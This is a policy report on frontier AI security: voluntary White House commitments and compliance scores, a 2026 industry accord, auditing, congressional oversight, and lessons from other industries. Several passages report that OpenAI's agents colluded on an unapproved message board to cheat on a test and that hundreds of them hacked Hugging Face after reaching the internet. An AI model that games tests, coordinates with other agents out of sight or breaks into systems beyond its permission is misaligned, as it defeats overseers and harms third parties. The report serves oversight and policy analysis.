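The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the package when it came out and thought it could be powerful even though it was voluntary. But the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have kept the commitments while leaving its existing models poorly guarded. The September text applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place.

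### How well the companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. The researchers looked for public proof that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. They accepted only what a company had published about itself, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its own score.

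The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and none met all three of its indicators.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Weight security indicators met, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 |
| Google | 77% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 |
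| Meta | 67% | 0 |
| Average of the other ten | 41% | 0 |

The figures for Google and Amazon on weight security follow from the average of 17 percent. The paper's results section gives that average as 22.9 percent, but it cannot exceed 21 percent, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two indicators.

Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look. The commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta publicly released the weights of its main models at the time. Salesforce and Palantir mostly build products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues say that the commitment did not suit every company that signed it. The six companies in the table, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, are a fairer sample because they have the most to protect. They averaged 44 percent on weight security, compared with 74 percent across all the commitments.

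A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The only things companies had promised to publish were their models' capabilities, limits and test results, so a developer with an excellent insider threat program might sensibly keep quiet about it. This only partly excuses the zeros, because at least one company showed that it met each of the weight security indicators. A company with good documents but poor practice would still have scored well, because the researchers could not inspect anyone's network and had to accept a credible written description as proof.

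All 16 companies easily earned points for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST's AI center. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information, which they did through testing agreements with the same center.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signers scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the leading companies may mostly have promised to do what they were already doing.

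They advised that the next set of commitments state precisely what counts as keeping a promise, tailor promises to each kind of company, and require disclosures that outsiders can verify, such as a report six months after signing.

### The September accord

The next set of commitments came on 29 September 2026. The idea grew out of a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported Zuckerberg's role.

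The result fits on one page. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*, summarizes its four layers:

1. Internal controls track a model's capabilities, and whether it is misaligned, during training and use. They concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on keeping models from hacking into systems.
2. A dedicated internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
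3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards function as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers containment, which the 2023 commitments barely addressed. But Edwards' summary does not mention protecting model weights from theft, the area where companies could show the least progress in 2024. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls under the accord without checking who can copy its models.

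Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed alongside President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos came to the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed in 2023. They run data centers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the security of some signers' models depends partly on companies that did not sign.

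Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Under the text, the four steps could later become law, and the companies were already doing some of them in some form, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

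### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the SI Force met the six companies and the White House published a schedule. The middle column below is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and its power to stop work |
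| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the audit covers and when it ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

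The board review is the weakest commitment. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold it, whereas they committed to having the standards in place. Companies face no penalty for missing any of the dates.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards to audit against. The audit itself has no deadline, so the board committee may meet before the auditor has finished or even properly started. The directors would then be reviewing the company's compliance based only on what its own staff told them. An early first meeting is still better than none, because the directors can ask what the auditor will be allowed to see.

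### What makes an audit informative

Suppose an auditor reports next year that a developer's safeguards are functioning as intended. How much that sentence is worth depends on five things.

**Scope** is what the auditor examined. A developer might give the auditor access to the systems that serve customers but not to the research cluster, which holds the newest weights and runs unreleased models. Even an honest report would then contain no information about the research cluster. The period covered also matters, because a company can improve its practices just for the week of an audit.

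**Criteria** are the standards an auditor checks the company against. A developer whose own rule limits access to model weights to "appropriate staff" may pass even if 400 people can read them, but it could fail a rule that set the limit at 20. Under the accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor who checks whether safeguards work as intended is checking them against the company's intentions. The SL5 standard or the federal catalog of controls would give all six auditors the same criteria.

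An auditor's access determines whether they can find problems the company has not already found or admitted. Documents and interviews will reveal a missing policy, but to find a network fault like the one that let OpenAI's agent reach the internet in September, an auditor needs to attack the real system, read the raw logs and talk to engineers without a manager present.

An auditor's independence depends partly on money and partly on who can dismiss the auditor or the directors it reports to. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company picks and pays it and it hopes to be hired again, or if it sells the company other services. Having the auditor report to directors helps if the directors are themselves independent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

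Finally, someone outside the company has to learn what the audit found. Zuckerberg said that all the companies' boards would review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The White House's December schedule includes no commitment to publish the reports or give them to an agency. A company could safely publish the auditor's name, the audit's scope, criteria and overall finding, and the number of serious problems still open, and give the full report to CAISSI in confidence.

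Access and publication pull against each other. The more an auditor sees, the more the company will want to control what comes out.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the July 2026 incident is so far the most thorough outside investigation of a frontier developer's failure. It examined one event rather than auditing controls against criteria, but its terms are public in unusual detail, and the same five questions apply to it.

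OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

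The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. They could not assess the company's safeguards, how far the agents had compromised its systems, how well it had investigated, or its plans to fix the problems. In a post summarizing the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. According to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards during training since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July.

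The excluded topics include most of what a security auditor would want to know. The report is good evidence of how a large group of agents came to attack another company, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's defenses were adequate before the attack or are adequate now.

Access within that scope was fairly good. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the data proved insufficient, according to passages of the report quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The investigators could not question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use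 it either.

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyze them. One of those models had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying, and they disclosed the problem. Still, an auditor should not have to depend on the audited company's product to read the evidence. A model from another developer would have been a better second reader, though OpenAI might have objected to sharing its agents' raw reasoning with a competitor's system.

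METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI did provide it with computing that would have cost a customer roughly $400,000. This poses little threat to METR's independence, because METR could use the computing only for the inquiry. METR's need for OpenAI's permission to investigate again is a bigger threat. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse METR access next time.

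According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but they have some reason to, since the report is 91 pages long, includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, and lists its own limits. The commenter's complaint is stronger when applied to scope, because OpenAI had little need to censor answers to questions it had already excluded.

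METR had proposed that companies log every incident of agent misbehavior and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine what motives drove the behavior and how training and working conditions produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The August inquiry examined the motives but not how they arose.

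### The argument for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments usually rely on four premises. Companies can make promises faster than Congress can pass laws. Promises leave room to experiment while nobody is sure which controls work. The companies understand their models better than officials do. And a company's concern for its reputation will make it keep its word. If all four are true, voluntary commitments should improve security sooner than a statute would, and at less cost.

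Making voluntary commitments is clearly faster than passing laws. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. According to Duball, Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House task force's AI principles and legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus in Congress was elusive.

Companies take longer to carry out promises than to make them. The companies needed nine weeks to agree on dates, and four months will have passed between the signing and the deadline for minimum standards. Most signers of the 2023 commitments had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, but eleven of the 16 had shown no progress on securing model weights. Congress would probably have been slower, so speed is a good reason to start with promises, but not to rely on them alone.

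**Flexibility.** Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. They also let a company follow one set of practices in countries with different laws. This flexibility is valuable in containment, where OpenAI has changed its methods several times since July. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety and security.

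A voluntary commitment can specify a result and let the company choose the method. For example, a developer could promise to detect any unauthorized copying of its model weights within an hour and decide how to do so. The 2023 commitments instead included "empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. Flexibility also makes joint action harder. If secure chips require several developers to place orders together, each can wait for the others, and a voluntary promise gives none of them a reason to go first.

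Trump told reporters that it is very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. Developers have the engineering knowledge, which is a good reason to have them help write the technical details.

A company can know about a weakness and still not fix it, though. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had the necessary expertise and overrode it. METR's inquiry also suggests that outsiders can do more than Trump implied, since three of them pieced together a complicated attack in six days once they had the records. Companies' expertise supports giving them a large part in writing the standards, but it is a much weaker reason to let them judge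 their own compliance.

The argument depends most heavily on companies caring about their reputations, because little else makes them keep a voluntary promise. Trump said of AI leaders that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and that they would be policing each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. There is some evidence that reputation matters. The best-known developers scored highest in 2024, and OpenAI opened its records to METR without any legal duty to do so. The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive claims also gives companies a reason to keep specific promises, though it gives them another reason to make vague ones.

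The best-known developers have the most worth stealing, so they might have invested in security even without outside scrutiny. OpenAI called in METR after the break-in had become public. A company whose weights are stolen without the public finding out faces no public pressure to do the same, and it may not know about the theft. Competitors would struggle to police it because they can't see inside its network and may have similar weaknesses.

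Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, telling the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. He overstates the case, since the leading companies adopted some protections voluntarily. But his objection is especially strong for weight security, because many of the outsiders a theft would harm are not customers, so their opinion of the company has little effect on its sales.

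Reputation would work better if outsiders could see more. Even a one-page public summary of each audit would let customers, investors and employees compare the companies.

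## How other industries set and enforced security practices

Power companies, hospitals, chemical plants and defense contractors all hold things whose loss or misuse would mostly hurt other people. Some of these industries began with voluntary standards or self-assessment, as frontier AI has, and moved to binding rules when these earlier measures fell short.

### RAND's comparison of seven regimes

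In a study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared American "compliance regimes", arrangements that get companies to adopt common security standards and check that they do. They count seven regimes but describe eight: nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, other defense contracts, and cloud services for federal agencies. They chose cases that differ in who leads, what needs protecting and whether companies may opt out. They did not select the regimes for success, and they warn against treating them as models.

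They compared each regime's leadership (including its powers, staff and expertise), requirements, checks and penalties. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, mainly about which controls AI developers find hardest and where the government could help. Few of the 17 worked at AI developers, and some officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over.

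Mitch and colleagues found that companies comply less with a regime that is weak in any of the four areas. They could not tell which regimes produce the best security because too little data is public. The study is better evidence about how to get companies to follow rules than about whether the rules stop attackers.

They offer four options for frontier AI without choosing among them. The last column gives their own judgment of each option.

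| Option | Legal basis | Who must comply | Who checks | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new law | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and hackers | High |
| Authorization for federal use | White House policy and purchasing rules | Developers whose models agencies use | Accredited outside assessors | Medium |
| Industry certification | An agreement among developers | Developers that join | Outside auditors accredited by the industry body | Medium to low |
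| Voluntary collaboration | None | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Low |

Mitch and colleagues think the mandatory option may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter options may be enough if the danger is more modest. Their version resembles the new regulator in some pending bills. A critical failure would cost a developer $10 million immediately and perhaps $5 million for each further day, up to a cap of, say, 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 further days. One with $500 million in revenue would reach its cap on the first day and face no further fines, even if its model were just as dangerous. The regulator could also suspend training, which would probably worry a developer in a close race more than the fines.

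In nuclear power, chemicals and health care, a federal agency writes the rules and checks compliance. The other regimes share this work with private bodies in three main ways: industry writes the standard and government enforces it, government writes the standard and third parties certify compliance, or buyers require the standard.

### Electricity: industry writes and government enforces

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry responded by forming a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary standards. Because utilities share power, one that falls short of the standards can black out its neighbors. But NERC could not enforce the standards, and some utilities did not fully follow them.

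The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) asked Congress for enforcement powers and got them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Compliance with its standards had been voluntary for almost four decades. NERC still writes the standards, and it audits utilities with the help of regional bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves each standard or sends it back, and can order NERC to address a problem. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

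This design uses the industry's engineering knowledge while keeping compliance mandatory, but it can produce weak standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2019 that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices NIST recommends.

Congress could treat the September accord as an early draft of such a system, since Meta's chief executive wrote the first version and nobody can enforce it. But AI developers have less reason than utilities to want strict rules for each other, because a theft from one developer may hurt the others but does not immediately shut them down.

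### Defense contractors: government writes and third parties certify

The Pentagon's contracts require companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defense information to follow a NIST standard. At first, contractors vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor login, one of the most basic protections.

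The Pentagon began building the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification that year. Its second phase would have required many contractors to get an independent assessment from 10 November 2026, according to Alspach's *CMMC* (2026). In July 2026 the department suspended that phase and ordered a 60-day review. Officials feared that the requirement would drive companies out of defense work and estimated that it would cost small businesses over $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that the suspension was still in place at the end of August. It was also still in place in October.

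Defense contractors must still meet the cybersecurity standard, but the Pentagon has gone back to letting them assess their own compliance (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). It had created the certification program because self-assessment failed. The certification requirement came from the department's own regulations, so two officials could suspend it without a vote in Congress.

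Many companies are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most contractors had reached the second level or were still working toward it. Redspin, which sells certification assessments, ran the survey, and contractors that had given up on certification were probably less likely to answer.

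Cost is a reasonable complaint for a machine shop with 20 employees, but a weak one for a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing.

Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies go through a similar program, FedRAMP, in which accredited assessors test a service and a government office authorizes it. The office has struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used unauthorized services instead. Weak tests can also make certification unreliable. Researchers found that some scanning tools used to assess businesses handling payment cards missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates.

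### Classified work and payment cards: buyers require

A company that wants classified contracts must first obtain a facility clearance, as Anthropic did, and follow detailed rules for handling classified information. A 1993 executive order created the program that sets these requirements. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the companies and can revoke their clearances, and an employee who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison.

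Close supervision is expensive. GAO found that the agency used more than 470 staff and over $160 million for this work in fiscal year 2025. That spending is about 16 times CAISI's budget. The agency recorded 815 security violations that year, and ExecutiveGov reports that 1,032 weaknesses were unresolved in September 2025. These counts don't show whether the program works, because more careful inspectors find more violations.

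The payment card industry has a private version of this design. Card networks such as Visa require shops and banks to meet a common standard, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. The networks enforce the standard mainly through contracts, which works because few shops can survive without cards. Mitch and colleagues conclude that even industry-led regimes depend on powers granted by government, which is true of electricity but less so of payment cards. In AI, the companies with comparable leverage are the suppliers of chips and data centers, and several of them also own or invest in frontier developers.

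A buyer's security rules may protect only what it buys. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can offer models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development networks. Defense purchasing rules for AI will need to cover those networks too, because they hold the newest model weights.

### Health care: rules without enough inspectors

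Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996 and left the details to the Department of Health and Human Services. Most organizations had to comply with the department's security rule starting in 2005. The department can fine violators, and willful violations can lead to prison. It also publishes a list of breaches that affect more than 500 people.

In the early years the department relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon's inspector general found the same problem with contractors, so the unreliability of self-assessment is the best-supported lesson in the RAND study. It should apply to AI too, because developers have the same reasons as hospitals to judge themselves leniently.

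The Department of Health and Human Services never had enough staff to check compliance with HIPAA properly. The law covers more than a million organizations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were 60, or one for every 16,000-plus organizations. Congress can write strict duties into law and still get weak compliance if it doesn't pay for inspectors.

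### Chemical plants: a program that Congress let expire

Congress authorized a security program for chemical plants in 2006, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023). The Department of Homeland Security had set it up by 2007. Plants reported their stocks of dangerous chemicals, and CISA, which later ran the program, classified about 3,200 sites as high-risk. Each of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, but could choose how to meet them. CISA was to inspect the sites every two years and could order them to correct faults, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

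CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third revealed security gaps, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). Murray ran the program and wrote to persuade Congress to restore it.

The program's legal authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes his objections that the program burdened businesses, kept new ones out and duplicated other agencies' work. He was partly right about duplication. In 2021, GAO had compared the program with eight other federal chemical security programs and found some overlapping requirements in six. But letting the whole program expire also removed the requirements that no other agency imposed.

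CISA could no longer inspect plants, require them to report their chemicals or enforce their security plans. Four months later, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals and that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed. She also wrote that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist among the staff it could no longer vet, but her own figures don't support this. The vetting had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years, or roughly one every nine months, so it would more likely have found nobody in an average four-month period.

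Three years later, Congress had not restored the program, and CISA told GAO that it had never assessed the effects of losing it. GAO asked for the old inspection data, but CISA no longer keeps them in a form that auditors can readily use. A voluntary program offers plants advice and assessments, but CISA has cut back some of those services. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

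Plant owners and CISA officials told GAO that the worst loss was the vetting of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot do this themselves because GAO and the department regard it as an inherently governmental function. The service covered about 500,000 people and cost about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that CISA offer the vetting on a voluntary basis, and CISA disagreed.

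An expiry date forces Congress to review a program, but it also lets a single senator help end one that almost the whole House supports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has the same weakness. A law on AI security could instead require a review every few years and keep the rules in force until Congress votes to change them. Services that only the government can provide, such as vetting, could have their own permanent authority.

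### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than most of these industries. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. A regulator with 60 investigators could assign six to each of ten AI developers, though 60 would be far too few for American health care. The number of frontier companies will stay this small only while training remains expensive, as Belfield acknowledges.

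The case for private certifiers is weaker in AI because there are so few companies to inspect. Certifiers are useful when an agency cannot visit thousands of sites itself, but a certifier with only six possible customers has a strong financial reason not to fail any of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. An AI regulator could do the same if it could hire people who understand the systems, though recruiting them may be harder than funding their salaries.

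AI models and the methods for building them also change much faster than a chemical plant does. Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found it no longer relevant. Clinton argues that a review at one point in time cannot govern systems that keep changing. The electricity industry's approach suits changing technology better than a detailed statute would, because the law sets who must comply and who can punish them, while engineers revise the controls. Performance standards like those for chemical plants would also go out of date slowly, but inspectors would have to judge whether a company's plan was good enough, which takes more skill than working through a checklist.

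The comparison is weaker for attacks by foreign states. Nuclear plants must be able to repel a defined group of armed attackers, but since 1967 federal rules have excused their owners from designing against attacks by a foreign government, leaving that defense to the US government. A law that simply ordered AI developers to reach SL5 would demand more of them than nuclear law demands of a power company, and a fine cannot make a company buy protection that is not on the market. The classified contracting program does expect companies to resist foreign spies, but the government vets their staff and tells them about threats.

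Most of these regimes also assume that the danger comes from an intruder or a disloyal employee. With AI, the danger can also come from the system being secured. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company during a test. Nuclear safety rules are a closer match than any of the security programs, because a reactor can cause a disaster with no attacker involved. A reactor's owner must convince the regulator that the design is safe before starting it up. The AI equivalent would be for a regulator to review a safety case, like those OpenAI has proposed, before a dangerous model runs in the test environment.

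Licensing a nuclear reactor takes years, but an AI developer may start several large training runs in a single year. A workable version of licensing for AI would approve the test environment once, let the developer reuse it, and require a new review when the developer changes the environment or a model escapes from it.

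## What congressional oversight is and how it can change company conduct

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, but it can question developers and agencies and force them to answer many of its questions.

*Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a guide from Congress's own research service, defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programs and policies. Oversight does not create legal duties, as lawmaking does, or apply them through rules, inspections and fines, as a regulator does. If a committee learns that 300 engineers at one developer can copy its model weights, the committee can publish the number and ask why it is so high, but only a statute, or an agency acting under one, could require the company to reduce it.

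Strictly speaking, congressional oversight covers only the government. When a committee questions OpenAI, it is gathering information for possible laws. The same constitutional power supports both kinds of inquiry, but Congress has much more leverage over agencies. For example, it created NIST, funds it every year and can rewrite its duties. A private developer doesn't depend on Congress in these ways unless it sells to the government.

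### Where the power comes from and where it stops

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's power to make laws implies a power to investigate, which the Constitution does not mention. A Senate committee was examining why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted certain people after the Teapot Dome bribery scandal, and had demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court thought the committee was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that Congress could pass laws about the Justice Department and that the testimony would help it do so, and it presumed that this was the committee's aim.

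*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set limits on congressional investigations. A labor organizer had refused to tell a House committee which of his former associates had been Communists, and the Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure, or investigate to punish.

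In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about subpoenas for President Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena for law enforcement and set stricter tests for demands that involve a president's papers. Wilhelm and colleagues see no sign that the Court meant to apply those tests to ordinary investigations, so the ruling gives AI companies little extra protection.

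An inquiry into weight security should easily meet these requirements, since Congress could legislate on the subject and members have already drafted bills. A subpoena meant to prove that a particular executive broke the hacking laws would be much easier to challenge. If a committee finds evidence of a crime, it can send it to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

A committee must also stay within the jurisdiction its chamber has given it. In 1953 the Supreme Court threw out the contempt conviction of a man whose organization sold political books, because the committee that questioned him could investigate only lobbying.

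### The tools

The speeds in this table are rough, and a determined company or agency can slow most of them down.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | What it can compel | Typical speed | How public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Anyone | Nothing | Weeks | Usually public |
| Briefing | Agencies and companies that agree | Nothing | Days to weeks | Private |
| Hearing | Anyone who agrees or receives a subpoena | Nothing without a subpoena | Weeks to months | Usually public |
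| Deposition (sworn testimony to staff) | Anyone, if the committee has the authority | Answers, if a subpoena backs it | Weeks to months | Private at first |
| Subpoena | Any person or company in the United States | Documents and testimony | Weeks, or most of a year if contested | The committee decides |
| GAO audit | Agencies, and companies in limited cases | Mainly agency records | Often a year or more | Usually a public report |
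| Required report | Usually agencies | A written answer on a set subject | Months after the law passes | Public, classified or both |
| Spending condition | Agencies and the companies they pay | Limits on how agencies use money | The yearly budget cycle | Public |
| Confirmation | Nominees for senior federal posts | Nothing, though the Senate can withhold its vote | Weeks to months | Mostly public |

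Most oversight happens through informal requests and staff conversations. Any member of Congress can write to a company, as 29 House Democrats did in August 2026, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). A company may ignore such a letter, but anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a committee's investigation can face up to five years in prison, even if not under oath. The statute covers inquiries under a committee's authority, so a company has to take more care with a letter from a committee chair than with the same letter from a lone member.

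Hearings put executives on the record, but they work best for simple questions. Members usually take turns of about five minutes, and a witness can use up much of that time with a long answer. In a deposition, committee lawyers can spend hours with an engineer, going through a network diagram and comparing the answers with what a colleague said the day before. Only some Senate committees can take depositions, and the House has to renew most of its committees' authority to take them in each new Congress.

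Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while a Senate chair generally needs the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote. The threat of a subpoena is often enough to secure testimony. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to testify to the House behind closed doors after Republicans threatened to subpoena him, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns* (2026). According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, and the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he would not appear voluntarily.

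A company can delay a congressional investigation for months by refusing to comply with a subpoena. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, for documents about how it screened ads for sex trafficking. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, did not comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. That August, a judge rejected his free speech defense and ordered him to comply. The order came ten months after the subpoena, and a frontier AI developer might release two or three models in that time.

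A statute lets the Senate sue private parties to enforce subpoenas, but the House has no such statute and its authority to sue is less settled. Either chamber can instead ask the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. But the department may decline, and a conviction doesn't force anyone to hand over the documents. Executives can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but a corporation has no such right and generally has to hand over its records.

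A developer normally cannot ask a court to block a congressional subpoena until it has defied the subpoena. It may have a better chance if the committee subpoenas its cloud provider instead, because courts are more willing to hear a challenge when a third party holds the records. In the *Mazars* case, for example, Trump sued to stop his banks and accountants from complying.

Required reports and spending conditions are partly lawmaking, because binding ones must pass both chambers and usually need the president's signature. Congress enacted 3,359 reporting requirements in 2017 and 2018, so a new report on AI security, such as those required by the NDAA, competes with many others for attention. Spending laws can be stronger than reporting requirements. The security program for chemical plants began as a rider, a provision added to the Department of Homeland Security's funding bill. Congress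 could similarly bar agencies from buying models from developers that have not passed an outside audit, though this would affect only developers that want federal customers.

During confirmation, senators can get promises from nominees to lead the NSA or NIST. These promises are not legally binding, and the Senate does not vote separately on who runs CAISSI or the SI Force.

### How far GAO can reach into a private developer

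According to GAO's protocols for dealing with agencies, it can evaluate a federal program when either chamber of Congress orders it to, when a committee of jurisdiction asks, or on its own initiative. But it has no general right to inspect a private AI developer, read its internal records or test its networks.

Agencies must give GAO information about their work. If an agency delays, GAO can send its head a formal request, which the agency must answer within 20 days, according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*. GAO can later sue for the records. GAO could therefore examine what CAISI has learned about developers and how well the center protects the models it tests. GAO has less power to get information from the NSA, because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

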